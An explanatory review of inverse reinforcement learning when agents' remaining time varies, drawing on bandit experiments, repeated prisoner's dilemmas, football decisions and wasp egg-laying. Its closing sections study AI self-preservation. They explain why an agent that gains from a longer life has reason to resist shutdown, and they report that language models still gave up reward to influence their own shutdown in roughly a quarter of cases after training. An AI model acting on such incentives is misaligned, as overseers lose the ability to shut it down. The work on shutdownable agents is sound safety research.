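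A larger test used a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible rewards, so the true one had a prior probability of 4 per cent. When the observer treated a learner as an expert, the true reward's probability was still barely above 4 per cent after 181 trajectories. Treating an expert as a learner was about as bad. The observer usually did much better when it knew that the agent was learning but had the wrong value for one parameter of the learning rule. For one learner in the middle of the range, the true reward's probability reached at least 20 per cent for most of the parameter values the observer might assume.

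In the same grid, learners revealed more than experts when the agents' choices were noisy, but less when the choices were very consistent. Giles and Chan used no data from people, but their results support the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them.

To tell learning from a horizon effect, an observer can compare beginners with experienced agents that have the same number of decisions left. If the agents are only planning toward an end, the two groups should behave the same way. The observer can also compare the agents' past outcomes, because two learners with equally long experience should behave differently if one was lucky and the other was not.

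### Gains already in hand

A woman who has already saved a good pension may take a risk that she would have refused at thirty. Her tastes need not have changed, because the same loss may simply matter less to her now. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model this with an agent that maximises the expected utility of its total reward:

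$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[U\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right)\right].$$

If $U$ is a straight line, the agent is the usual one. If $U$ flattens as the total grows, the agent avoids risk. In the paper's example, someone must choose between 50 euros for certain and a gamble that pays 150 euros or nothing. Many people would take the 50 euros if they had earned nothing so far, but might gamble if they had already earned 1,000.

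Suppose an agent at the near site is making its last decision. Staying pays 1, and the trip now pays 3 or 0 with equal probability. The agent's utility $U$ is the square root of its total earnings. If it has earned nothing so far, staying gives a utility of 1 and travelling gives 0.87 on average, so it stays. If it has already earned 1, staying gives 1.41 and travelling gives (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 on average, so it travels.

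An agent that has never left the near site has earned 1 for every step it has taken, so its total gains equal its age in steps. An observer could therefore mistake the effect of those gains for a growing taste for travel. To separate the two, the observer could give some agents an extra payment at the start. This would change the choices of an agent with a square-root utility, but not those of an agent whose tastes depend on its age or one that is responding only to its horizon.

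The test works in only one direction, because an agent whose choices don't respond to past gains may still be risk-averse. For example, an agent with utility $-e^{-x}$, where $x$ is its total earnings, dislikes risk but ignores what it has already earned.

This explanation depends on chance. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if actions have certain outcomes, the utility doesn't change what a perfect optimiser does, because the largest total reward also has the largest utility. The utility could still change how a soft-optimal agent behaves, because it changes how much better one total is than another.

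They asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a task with five decisions, for different states, stages and amounts already earned. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount earned. This suggests that past gains matter to many people, at least in hypothetical choices. But the sample is small, and the count can't distinguish a considered attitude to risk from inconsistent answers.

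Even an observer who knows the reward may be unable to determine the utility from the agent's choices. The agent that travels after earning 1 shows only that $U(4) + U(1)$ is at least twice $U(2)$, and many functions satisfy this. Lazzati and Metelli give cases in which two utilities fit the same behaviour but have no best policy in common after the rewards or transition probabilities change. Observing the agent in more environments narrows the possibilities. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility would be unique if the observer saw the agent's best policies in every possible environment, but no one could collect that much data.

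### Explanations that choices cannot separate

Some pairs of explanations lead to the same choices in every situation an observer could record. The most general case is unrestricted reward drift, which can fit any policy, as Cao and colleagues' formula shows, and so can match the choices predicted by any other explanation. This remains true if the observer assumes that the agent looks only three steps ahead or discounts hyperbolically, since suitable rewards can offset whatever value such an agent places on the future. Observing agents with different horizons doesn't help if the reward may depend on both the steps taken and the steps left. Every test in this section therefore assumes some limit on how tastes can change.

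An observer who doesn't know what the agent has experienced also can't tell a changed taste from a new belief. Someone who stops going to a restaurant may have had a bad meal there or may have lost interest in the food. Records of her meals would help, but if her tastes may also depend on what she has eaten, the two explanations again fit equally well.

Choices also can't distinguish an attitude to risk from a preference about the final state. If the state includes the total reward so far, Lazzati and Metelli's agent can be described as having no running reward and receiving $U$ of the total when time runs out, which makes the utility a terminal reward. A retired man who avoids risk will therefore make the same choices as one who values additional final wealth less the more he has. Likewise, exponential impatience leads to the same choices as a constant chance that the task will end early.

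Finally, a steady drift in tastes can look like a difference between groups. Suppose the far site gives a reward of 3, while the reward for the trip is −0.5 at an agent's first decision and falls by 0.5 at each later one. If the agents foresee this, those with a horizon of four behave exactly as if the rewards were always 3.5 for the far site and −2 for the trip, and those with a horizon of six as if they were always 3.5 and −3. One observer could conclude that all agents dislike the trip more as they age, and another that nobody's tastes change but agents with longer horizons dislike the trip more from the start. Both would predict every choice correctly at every horizon. To decide between them, an observer would have to know how the agents came to have their horizons. If a lottery assigned them, the groups should have started with the same tastes, and the first conclusion would be the better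 one.

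## Experiments and field data in which the time left varies

Experimenters can give the same person a short game and a long one in random order, start both the same way, and see whether her first choice differs. Sports matches and the lives of animals provide weaker evidence, because other things usually change too as the end approaches.

### One free choice or six

In the Horizon Task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking* describes a version in which each machine pays between 1 and 100 points with a standard deviation of 8, and the two averages differ by 4 to 30 points. Players know that one machine is better on average, but not which one. The experimenter tells the player which machine to choose for the first four choices of each game, and the player then gets either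 one free choice or six.

Researchers compare the first free choice in short and long games. According to *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, the dictated choices are identical in both, apart from the length of the machines on the screen. By her first free choice, a player has therefore made four choices and seen the same kind of evidence in both games, and only the number of choices left differs. An agent whose behaviour depended only on its age would choose the same way in both. The same people play both kinds of game in mixed order, so differences in taste between groups can't explain the result.

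A player with one free choice can't use anything she learns from it. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that with six, it can be worth using an early choice to learn about the less familiar machine. Suppose one machine has paid 50 points in a single play, while the other has averaged 50 over three plays. With one free choice, a player who wants only points has no reason to prefer either. With six, suppose she tries one machine and then sticks with whichever looks better. If she had no expectations before the game, trying the less familiar machine first is worth about 6.7 points more over the whole game than trying the other first. She should try it even if its single payout was almost 4 points below the other machine's average.

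A planner who wants only points would seek out unfamiliar options in long games but not in short ones. An observer who ignored the time left would attribute the same behavior to a taste for novelty that is strong in long games and absent in short ones.

*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* explains how researchers use the task to measure two kinds of exploration. Directed exploration is the increase, from short games to long ones, in how often people choose the machine they have seen less of. Random exploration is the increase in how often they choose the machine with the lower average when they have seen both equally often. Wilson and colleagues found that people do more of both when they have more choices left. Comparing each player's choices in long games with her own choices in short games removes the effect of any constant liking or dislike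 of uncertainty.

The planning model with a constant reward readily explains directed exploration, but random exploration is harder to interpret. If a player has seen each machine twice, playing either one gives her equal information about which is better, so choosing the one that looks worse reduces her expected total reward by the same amount whether she has one or two free choices left. With six choices left, the loss may be smaller because she might well try both machines anyway, so some of the extra randomness could come from planning. But *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes random exploration as noise that people can increase when exploring is more useful.

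If people do adjust their noise in this way, $\lambda$ depends on the time left, and an observer who treats it as constant will misjudge the rewards. In the two-site example, if $\lambda$ is 1 at the last decision and 2 with two decisions left, the agent travels 37 per cent of the time at the earlier decision, instead of 26 per cent. An observer who assumes that $\lambda$ is always 1 would infer that the far site pays 2.5 more per step than the near site, when the true difference is 2.

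Directed and random exploration also seem to depend on different things. The frontopolar cortex study used magnetic brain stimulation and found that the region plays a role only in directed exploration. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* reports less random exploration in older adults. The older players had as many choices left in each game as younger ones would have had, so the approaching end of the game can't explain the difference.

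*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links the task to impatience. We would expect some link, because a person who gives little weight to later rewards gains little from learning about the machines. But participants in the study of older adults completed 144 games in 30 to 45 minutes, or less than 20 seconds per game, and ordinary impatience should hardly matter over such a short time. The correlation may instead reflect a more general tendency to look ahead.

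The task can also show what happens when an observer overestimates how far ahead people plan. Suppose a player with six free choices considers only the current choice and the next one. She would try the less familiar machine only if its payout was at most about 1.2 points below the other's average. An observer who assumed she was planning for all six choices would expect her to accept a gap of almost 4 points, and would infer that she disliked the less familiar machine by the equivalent of about 5 points. Her choices in the one-choice games would contradict this by showing no such dislike. Games with two, three and four free choices would also help show where additional choices stop making a difference to her.

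### Cooperation near the last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play a known number of rounds and care only about money. In the last round, both should defect. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, they should defect then too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts no cooperation, however many rounds they play.

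Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with students at New York University in games of four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation paid each player 51 points and mutual defection 39. In the easy version, a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 points and the cooperator got 22. In the difficult version, those payoffs were 87 and 5. There were three sessions for each combination of version and length. Each student played 20 or 30 games of the same type, with a new random partner each time. The table gives the cooperation rates from the sixteenth game on.

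| Version | Rounds | Trust needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 88% | 3% |

Comparing first rounds isolates the effect of the time left fairly well, because new partners had not yet done anything to each other. Doubling the number of rounds raised first-round cooperation by 37 percentage points in the difficult version and 43 in the easy one. Comparing first and last rounds isolates the effect less well, because by the last round many pairs had already stopped cooperating, and some players may have been retaliating.

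The "trust needed" column comes from a simple calculation by Embrey and colleagues, which assumes that a partner either always defects or cooperates until someone defects. In the easy version with four rounds, cooperating throughout with the cooperative type yields 4 × 51 = 204 points, and defecting from the start yields 63 + 3 × 39 = 180. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating in the first round only yields 139 and defecting throughout yields 156. So cooperating is better if the player thinks at least 41 per cent of partners are cooperative. With eight rounds, the possible gain from cooperating is larger and the possible loss is the same, so the figure falls to 19 per cent.

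Embrey and colleagues tested whether people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through so many rounds, as many researchers had thought. They designed the difficult game with eight rounds and the easy game with four to require the same trust, so students should have cooperated more in the longer game if the number of steps of reasoning mattered in itself. In the first 15 games, the first-round cooperation rate was about 49 per cent in both. From the sixteenth game on, it was 12 points higher in the longer game, but the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that a longer horizon acts mainly by making cooperation more valuable, but with only three sessions of each type, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 12 points.

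The students learned to defect earlier, but slowly. Among pairs playing the easy eight-round version, the most common round for cooperation to break down, apart from the first, came about one round earlier for every ten games played. A player who expects her partner to start defecting in round five does best to start in round four. Once enough players do this, it becomes best to start in round three. Through experience, the students took some of the steps of backward induction that they hadn't worked out in advance. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated much longer play. Even after 1,000 games of the easy eight-round version, more than 80 per cent of the simulated players cooperated in the first round.

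An observer who assumed that the students reasoned all the way back from the end would see no later benefit in cooperating in round one, and would have to explain it by a liking for cooperation. That liking would have to be strong in the first round, almost disappear by the eighth, and return as soon as the next game began. A change in taste that reverses itself up to 29 times is hard to believe. The students' behaviour is much easier to explain if they wanted money throughout and had realistic expectations about their partners.

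A partner is part of a player's environment, so an observer needs to know what the player expects the partner to do. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they thought the other would do, in games with and without a known last round. The answers were generally accurate, and players expected behaviour to develop differently in the two kinds of game. An observer could infer rewards from players' choices using such answers instead of the theoretical assumption that everyone defects.

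### Fourth downs in American football

In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball 10 yards. On the fourth, the coach usually chooses among three options. The team can go for it, which means trying to gain the remaining yards, but the opponent gets the ball in a good position if the attempt fails. It can also try a field goal, worth 3 points, or punt, kicking the ball far down the field to the opponent. The same position on the field recurs with different amounts of time on the clock, so fourth downs look like a natural experiment on the time left.

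Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, analysed decisions from the 2014 to 2022 National Football League seasons. They fixed the rewards at 3 points for a field goal and 6.95 for a touchdown (the average value including the extra points that follow), and inferred each coach's attitude to risk, expressed as a quantile. A coach with a quantile of 0.3 judges each option by a result that it has at least a 70 per cent chance of matching or beating, so a lower quantile means more caution. For any group of decisions, the method selects the quantile for which the recommended decisions differ least often from the coaches' actual ones.

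In almost all situations, coaches were more cautious than a statistical model that maximizes the chance of winning. They were more willing to take risks in the opponent's half of the field than in their own, and became bolder over the nine seasons.

Sandholtz and colleagues left the time remaining and the score out of the state because they had too little data for each combination, and they valued positions as if the game went on forever. To make up for this, they repeated the analysis for groups of decisions with similar chances of winning. Coaches took about the same risks in the last quarter as earlier, except when their chance of winning was below 20 per cent, in which case they took much more risk in the last quarter. The further a team had fallen behind and the less time remained, the more closely its coach's decisions matched the win-probability model.

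Sandholtz and colleagues treat this as a change in risk preferences, but a constant wish to win would also produce it. Suppose a team trails by 4 points and must choose between a field goal attempt with a 90 per cent chance of success and a touchdown attempt with a 20 per cent chance. Early in the game, the field goal looks better because it yields 2.7 points on average, against about 1.4 for the touchdown. On the last play, only a touchdown can win. A coach who switched from the field goal to the touchdown would seem to have moved from a quantile between 0.1 and 0.8 to one above 0.8, but the coach's goal would be the same throughout if winning is a terminal reward that depends on the final score.

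The win-probability model itself provides some evidence for this reading. Its recommendations are always chosen to win, yet when Sandholtz and colleagues translated them into quantiles, they were surprised that these too appeared to favor more risk in the opponent's half. They suggest that part of the difference comes from biased data, because stronger teams go for it more often and also succeed more often. Whatever the cause, an agent with one fixed aim can appear to have several attitudes to risk if the observer's model leaves something out.

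A wish to win doesn't explain why coaches were so cautious the rest of the time. They may fear blame for a failed gamble, and a coach who is about to lose anyway has less to fear. Both this fear and planning toward the end of the game would make coaches bolder late in games they are losing, so the data can't separate the two. Researchers could at least fit a model that includes the score and the clock in its state and treats winning as the terminal reward, then measure how much of the pattern remains unexplained.

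The researchers also faced a common identification problem. A coach who always punts can't punt any more often, so beyond a certain point, greater caution doesn't change the data. And when the researchers allowed separate risk attitudes for three or more parts of the field, several ways of dividing it tied for the best fit, so they allowed only two, one for each half of the field.

### Wasps with less time to lay

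Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on other insects, and the larvae feed on the host. A host that another wasp has already used is worth less, because the larvae compete. Whether to accept such a host should depend on how long the wasp has left to find a better one.

Suppose a wasp has one egg left. At each step she has a 25 per cent chance of finding a fresh host, worth 1, and a 25 per cent chance of finding a used one, worth 0.4. She has just found a used host. If she has one more step after this one, saving the egg is worth 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 on average, so she should lay it now. If she has two more steps, saving it is worth 0.525, so she should wait. An observer who ignored the time left might wrongly conclude that wasps value used hosts more near the end of their lives.

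In 1993, Roitberg and colleagues gave wasps cues that their lives would be shorter and observed where they laid their eggs. Biologists have since gathered evidence that life expectancy strongly influences whether a wasp uses an already parasitised host. Egg load, energy reserves and the number of competitors also influence this decision, so an observer has to hold them fixed too. For example, an old wasp may have fewer eggs than a young one, which gives her a reason to be choosier, while her shorter future gives her a reason to be less choosy.

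Experimenters can't tell an insect how long it will live, so they have to use cues. One possible cue is a fall in barometric pressure, which often comes before a storm. Pellegrino, Peñaflor and colleagues (2013), in *Weather Forecasting by Insects*, note that strong winds and heavy rain can greatly shorten insects' lives, and that there is some evidence that insects adjust their flight, mating and foraging to changes in pressure. But a coming storm also makes flying more dangerous now, so a change in behaviour could be a response to that danger or to having less time left.

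Houchat, Castelo and Crespo (2024), in *Barometric pressure decrease induces density-dependent changes in foraging behaviour*, tested the larvae of a parasitoid fly, which search for hosts by smell. Falling pressure affected the motivation to search in larvae that had grown up with few competitors. A sudden fall also impaired the larvae's ability to find their way to a host, however crowded they had been, but a gentler fall did not. Houchat and colleagues suggest that the sudden fall may have stopped the larvae from recognising the host's scent. If so, an observer who took the larvae's failure to reach a host for a decision would mistake a failure of perception for a preference.

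*Weathering the hunt* found that three kinds of predatory insect ate less at low pressure, although they spent as much time foraging. The paper interprets this as a way of managing risk, but eating less could also be a horizon effect. Eating is partly an investment in later reproduction, so an animal with little time left has less to gain from it. Low pressure could thus make a wasp readier to lay eggs and a predator less eager to eat, without changing what either animal values.

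Even in a well-studied species, the planning model may fit only roughly. Heimpel (1998) used simulations to compare two rules of behaviour for a parasitoid, one estimated from real insects and one derived from theory. Lifetime reproduction was 10 to 30 per cent lower under the real insects' rule, depending on how often the insects died and how often they met hosts. An observer who assumed that the insects followed the best possible rule would have to explain this shortfall through the rewards they inferred. The theory may also have left out something that matters to the insects, in which case the true shortfall is smaller.

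An announced deadline can be as ambiguous as falling pressure. A language-model agent told that it has two steps left may change its plans, but it may also treat the message as an instruction to hurry. The experimenter can easily hold everything else fixed by copying the agent's whole record and changing only the stated number of steps. To measure the effect of the message itself, the experimenter could add a control task in which extra steps bring no benefit, so that a planner would have no reason to act differently with two steps left than with twenty.

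### How planning errors end up in the reward

An observer who assumes that people plan further ahead than they do will infer the wrong rewards. In the two-site example, when agents far from the end planned only three decisions ahead, the estimate of the far site's advantage fell from 2 to about 1.1. When they planned only two ahead, it fell to 0.3. The observer would conclude that these agents hardly care about the far site, when they actually don't look far enough ahead to see most of its benefit.

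The repeated games show that short-sightedness is only one source of such errors. The students' choices depended strongly on the number of rounds, and much of that effect matches the value of cooperating with a partner who might cooperate in return. The standard theory is wrong mainly about how the students expect others to behave, so an observer who corrected only for planning depth could still infer the wrong rewards.

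Choices at the very end are less vulnerable to both mistakes about the future. At the last decision, an agent that looks one step ahead does as well as one that could look a hundred steps ahead, and there is no later play to misjudge. This is probably why a simple constant aim fits best there. About 96 per cent of experienced students defected in the last round, as people who want money should, and losing coaches came closer to maximising their chance of winning late in the game than they did earlier.

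An observer could therefore start with the last decision, which in the two-site example reveals the penalty for the trip if the terminal reward is known. The observer would then have to infer the other rewards and the planning depth together from choices at several longer remaining lifetimes.

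## Lifetimes that are uncertain or that the agent can change

So far, nearly every agent has had a fixed number of decisions and known that number. Few people know the year they will stop working, and many can choose to stop earlier or later. Uncertainty about the end can hide the variation an observer relies on, but an agent's choices about when to stop can reveal something about what it wants that its choices within a fixed lifetime never do.

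### A constant chance of ending

Suppose that after each decision the agent's life ends with probability $q$. A reward $i$ steps away reaches the agent only if it survives that long, which has probability $(1-q)^i$. On average, the reward is therefore worth $\gamma^i (1-q)^i$ times its size, and the agent acts as if its discount factor were $\gamma(1-q)$. For a perfect optimiser,

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big( (1-q)\,V(s') + q\,g(s') \big) \Big].$$

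The value has no index $k$ because the agent learns nothing about how long it has left by surviving. After a hundred steps it expects as many more decisions as it did at the start, so its choices don't depend on how many steps have passed. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove that this random end and ordinary discounting give the same expected total, a result they trace to Derman in 1970. Schultheis and colleagues point out that in continuous time, only exponentially distributed lifetimes have this memoryless property.

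In the two-site example, an agent with $q = 0.25$ and no other discounting expects four decisions. Staying for good is worth 4 and travelling at once is worth 7, as they are for an agent with exactly four decisions left. But this agent expects four more however long it has lived. A perfect optimiser travels at once if $q$ is below 0.4 and never travels if it is above. A soft-optimal agent with $q = 0.25$ has a 59 per cent chance of travelling at every date.

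An observer therefore gets only one probability from the near site, whereas a known deadline would give a new one for each remaining lifetime. The observer also cannot separate the agent's patience from its risk of ending. A combined factor of 0.72 could come from a discount factor of 0.9 and a 20 per cent risk, or from a discount factor of 0.8 and a 10 per cent risk.

The terminal reward is also hard to distinguish from the running reward, since the agent has a chance $q$ of receiving it after every step. With $q = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 1$, a terminal reward of 4 at the far site has the same effect as adding 1 to the reward for travelling there and 1 to the reward for each step spent there. Comparing groups with different known values of $q$ could help separate the two rewards, much as Cao and colleagues compared agents with different discount factors.

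### A chance that changes with age

For people and animals, the risk of dying usually rises late in life. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of ending after its first decision, 20 per cent after its second, and so on up to 100 per cent after its tenth. At the start, it expects to make 3.7 decisions. Counting the current decision, it expects 3.0 if it reaches its second and 2.4 if it reaches its third. Travelling beats staying for good only if the agent expects more than 2.5 decisions. A perfect optimiser therefore travels from the near site at its first or second decision and stays from the third onward.

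A known deadline is the extreme case, where the agent's lifetime has no risk of ending before the last decision and is certain to end after it. Schultheis and colleagues write $S(t)$ for the probability of surviving to time $t$, and weight a reward at a later time $\tau$ by $S(\tau)/S(t)$. Unless survival is exponential, this weight depends on the agent's age as well as the delay, so the best policy can also depend on age. An observer who knows the risk at each age can use this variation just as they would use variation in the time left.

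The agent may also be unsure of the risk and learn about it by surviving. Sozou showed in 1998 that this can produce hyperbolic discounting. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of an animal that may lose its stored food to a raider. If the animal knows the risk is constant, it should discount exponentially. If it doesn't know how large the risk is, it should average over the possibilities, and an average of exponential curves approximates a hyperbola.

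The lost reward in that example is a food store, but the same calculation works for the agent's own life. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Its probability of surviving $i$ steps is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^i \, dq = \frac{1}{1+i},$$

which is the hyperbolic weight with $\kappa = 1$. Having survived $n$ steps, the agent thinks that high risks are less likely, and the weight becomes $1/(1 + i/(n+1))$. It is still a hyperbola, but $\kappa$ has fallen from 1 to $1/(n+1)$.

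Unlike the impatient agents described earlier, the learning agent keeps to its plans. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the naive agent joins but then goes home, because exercising gives −16 at once and the later benefit of 30 counts only half. The learning agent has survived one step when it makes this choice, so it weights the benefit by two thirds. Exercising is then worth −16 + 20 = 4, so it exercises.

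A perfect optimiser that learns in this way stays at the near site for one step and then travels. (Its expected total is infinite because the weights $1/(1+i)$ have an infinite sum, but it can still compare two departure dates by the steps on which they differ.) Like the earlier agent that looked further ahead as it got older, it becomes more willing to travel with age, and an observer could again mistake this for a growing preference for the far site.

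### The lifetime the agent believes it has

An agent plans for the lifetime it believes it has. A woman whose parents both died at sixty may decline a training course at fifty because she doesn't expect to benefit from it for long. An observer who calculates her remaining years from the official retirement age would infer that she dislikes the course.

The mistake can be large. Suppose a soft-optimal agent at the near site has ten decisions left but believes it has two, and travels 26 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the rewards at both sites, but assumes the agent knows it has ten decisions left, would infer that the trip's reward is about −18, when it is actually −2. Each of the eight decisions the agent doesn't expect would add about 2 to the advantage of travelling over staying, so the observer infers a trip reward that is 16 lower to explain the agent's choices.

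Beliefs can also look like impatience. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that Sozou's account leaves no role for a dislike of waiting. On that account, a person who discounts steeply thinks that delayed rewards are less likely to arrive. Convincing her that the rewards were safe would therefore make her more patient, which would not happen if she disliked waiting in itself.

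The observer could try the same approach with lifetimes, by giving the agent credible information about how long it has left. If the agent with ten decisions starts travelling 86 per cent of the time, its earlier reluctance came from its belief about how long it had left. If it still travels only 26 per cent of the time, either it dislikes the journey or it doesn't believe the information. Asking it how long it expects to last could help the observer tell which.

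### When the agent can choose to stop

In many tasks, the agent's behaviour affects when the task ends. Ribera Borrell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose task ends when it reaches a target. They show that the expected total reward is the expected number of steps multiplied by the average reward per step, both of which depend on the policy. Learning methods often leave out the expected number of steps, on the grounds that it only rescales each update. But this number changes as the agent learns, and including it made training faster in most of their experiments.

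If the lifetime is fixed, an observer can't recover a constant $c$ added to every running reward. By the same formula, this constant adds $c$ times the expected number of steps to the total. If the agent can affect how long it lasts, a positive $c$ favours policies that last longer and a negative one favours policies that end sooner.

Suppose a perfect optimiser is at the near site with four decisions left, and someone unexpectedly offers it a one-time reward of 5 to stop at once. Its best plan is worth 7, so it refuses. If every step's reward were 1 lower, its best plan would be worth 3 and it would accept. Without the offer, its behaviour would not distinguish the two cases.

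The observer already knows how the rewards compare with one another, so the value of the best plan is $4r_{\text{near}} + 3$. If the agent refuses 5 and accepts 8, the reward at the near site is between 0.5 and 1.25. If the agent is soft-optimal, the observer can find the reward exactly, because the agent's log-odds of accepting are the payment minus the value of continuing, divided by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent accepts the payment of 5 about 10 per cent of the time with the original rewards and 86 per cent with the lower ones.

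The constant can matter a great deal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent, designed by Martin and others in 2016, whose rewards are all negative except for a reward of zero in a shutdown state. It shuts itself down as soon as it can. Subtracting 4 from every reward in the two-site example would produce such an agent. If it couldn't stop, it would travel and stay exactly as the agent in the original example does, so an observer couldn't tell that it would prefer to stop immediately.

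The observer would learn even more from offers at both sites and at several remaining lifetimes. Each offer reveals the value $V_k(s)$ of continuing from that point, and these values are the free numbers in Cao and colleagues' formula. Once the observer knows them, the formula gives the running rewards at every decision but the last, even if those rewards change with time. At the last decision, the running and terminal rewards appear only as a sum, which the observer can separate if the running reward is time-homogeneous.

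All this assumes that the observer knows what the payment is worth to the agent, and that the agent doesn't mind stopping as such. It also assumes that an agent that accepts the payment gets it instead of its terminal reward. If the agent got both, potential shaping would change the values of stopping and continuing by the same amount, and the earlier ambiguity would return.

### Agents with no preference about length

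An agent that gains from a longer life has a reason to prevent others from ending it. At the near site, the best total is 2 with two decisions left and 7 with four. A perfect optimiser would therefore give up any amount less than 5 to gain the two extra decisions, or to stop someone from taking them away. This incentive is one source of the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the problem as designing agents that shut down on request, don't try to prevent the request and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

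The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed removing the motive instead of balancing it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, want agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). It has two parts:

1. Given two trajectories with the same number of steps before shutdown, the agent often prefers one to the other.
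2. Given two trajectories with different numbers of steps, it never does.

They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it always chooses $X$ when offered both, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent would always choose a four-step life with a total of 7 over a four-step life with a total of 4, but would choose at random between either of them and a two-step life with a total of 2.

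No single utility scale can represent such choices. If the two-step life had the same utility as each of the four-step lives, the four-step lives would have the same utility as each other, but the agent prefers one of them. The agent's preferences are deliberately incomplete. Earlier theorems suggested that agents will often have reason to cause or prevent their own shutdown, but those theorems assumed that agents can rank every pair of options.

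Real choices rarely lead to one certain trajectory. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, explain that POST and some further conditions imply a rule for uncertain prospects, called Neutrality+. If two prospects could each end after any length in the same finite set $L$, the agent chooses the prospect $X$ with the larger sum

$$\sum_{l \in L} u_l(X),$$

where $u_l(X)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the life has length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear. The agent behaves as though it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down.

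Suppose an agent at the near site will have either two or four decisions. Staying throughout yields a total reward of 2 or 4, and travelling at once yields 1 or 7. If utility is just the total reward, the sums across the two lengths are 6 for staying and 8 for travelling, so the Neutrality+ agent travels however likely each length is. An ordinary perfect optimiser stays if it thinks the longer life has a 10 per cent chance, because staying yields 2.2 on average and travelling 1.6. It would also give up 1 unit of reward to raise that chance to 90 per cent. The Neutrality+ agent would refuse, because giving up the reward would leave it worse off at each length.

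### Training for neutrality

To train a POST agent, Thornley and colleagues have it repeat the same task many times and reduce its reward for lengths it has already chosen often. They call this Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). In the $i$-th repetition, a coin of value $c$ gives a reward of

$$\delta^{\,n - (i-1)/j} \cdot \frac{c}{m},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, $j$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the largest total it could collect in a life of that length. The constant $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1.

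Suppose there are two lengths, $\delta = 0.9$, and the agent has chosen the long one in eight of the ten repetitions so far. Choosing it again multiplies the reward by $0.9^3$, or 0.73, while choosing the short one multiplies it by 1.37. The agent can't remember earlier repetitions, so it can't alternate and has to randomise. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward chooses all the available lengths equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

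They tested the method in small grids where an agent collects coins. In their main example, the agent has four steps, and entering a certain cell adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short life and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 repetitions. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when it chooses two lengths equally often. Usefulness is the average fraction the agent collects of the maximum coin value available at the length it chose.

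| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

Judging by their neutrality, the ordinary agents chose the long life about 97 per cent of the time. The DReST agents chose it about half the time and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

These agents stored a separate policy for every situation in a single grid, so the results did not show whether neutrality would carry over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. Networks trained with two standard learning algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and their usefulness scores were 11 and 18 per cent higher than those of ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice may have reduced overfitting. A language model trained on written versions of the task scored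 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness on new prompts.

A harder test is whether such a model will give something up to influence its own shutdown. In a post on a later version of this work, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, the researchers report that training lowered the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Before training, this sacrifice was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, and after training it almost never was. This is a large improvement on a kind of choice the models had not been trained on, but a fully neutral agent would never make the sacrifice, and these models still did in about a quarter of cases.

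### Objections to same-length preferences

An agent that chooses lengths at random might also resist shutdown at random. Thornley and colleagues reply that outside the training grids, resisting shutdown almost always uses up resources the agent could have put toward its goals. They compare an agent that resisted anyway to a person who freely decides to settle a matter by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour, though they call their detailed argument somewhat speculative. The probabilities of 0.30 and 0.23 suggest that training has not removed it yet.

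Another difficulty is that nobody will know $m$ for a complicated task. Thornley and colleagues therefore left it out and gave one length a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. But a neutrality of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89 per cent of the time, so the value of this result depends heavily on the argument that such an uneven choice is good enough.

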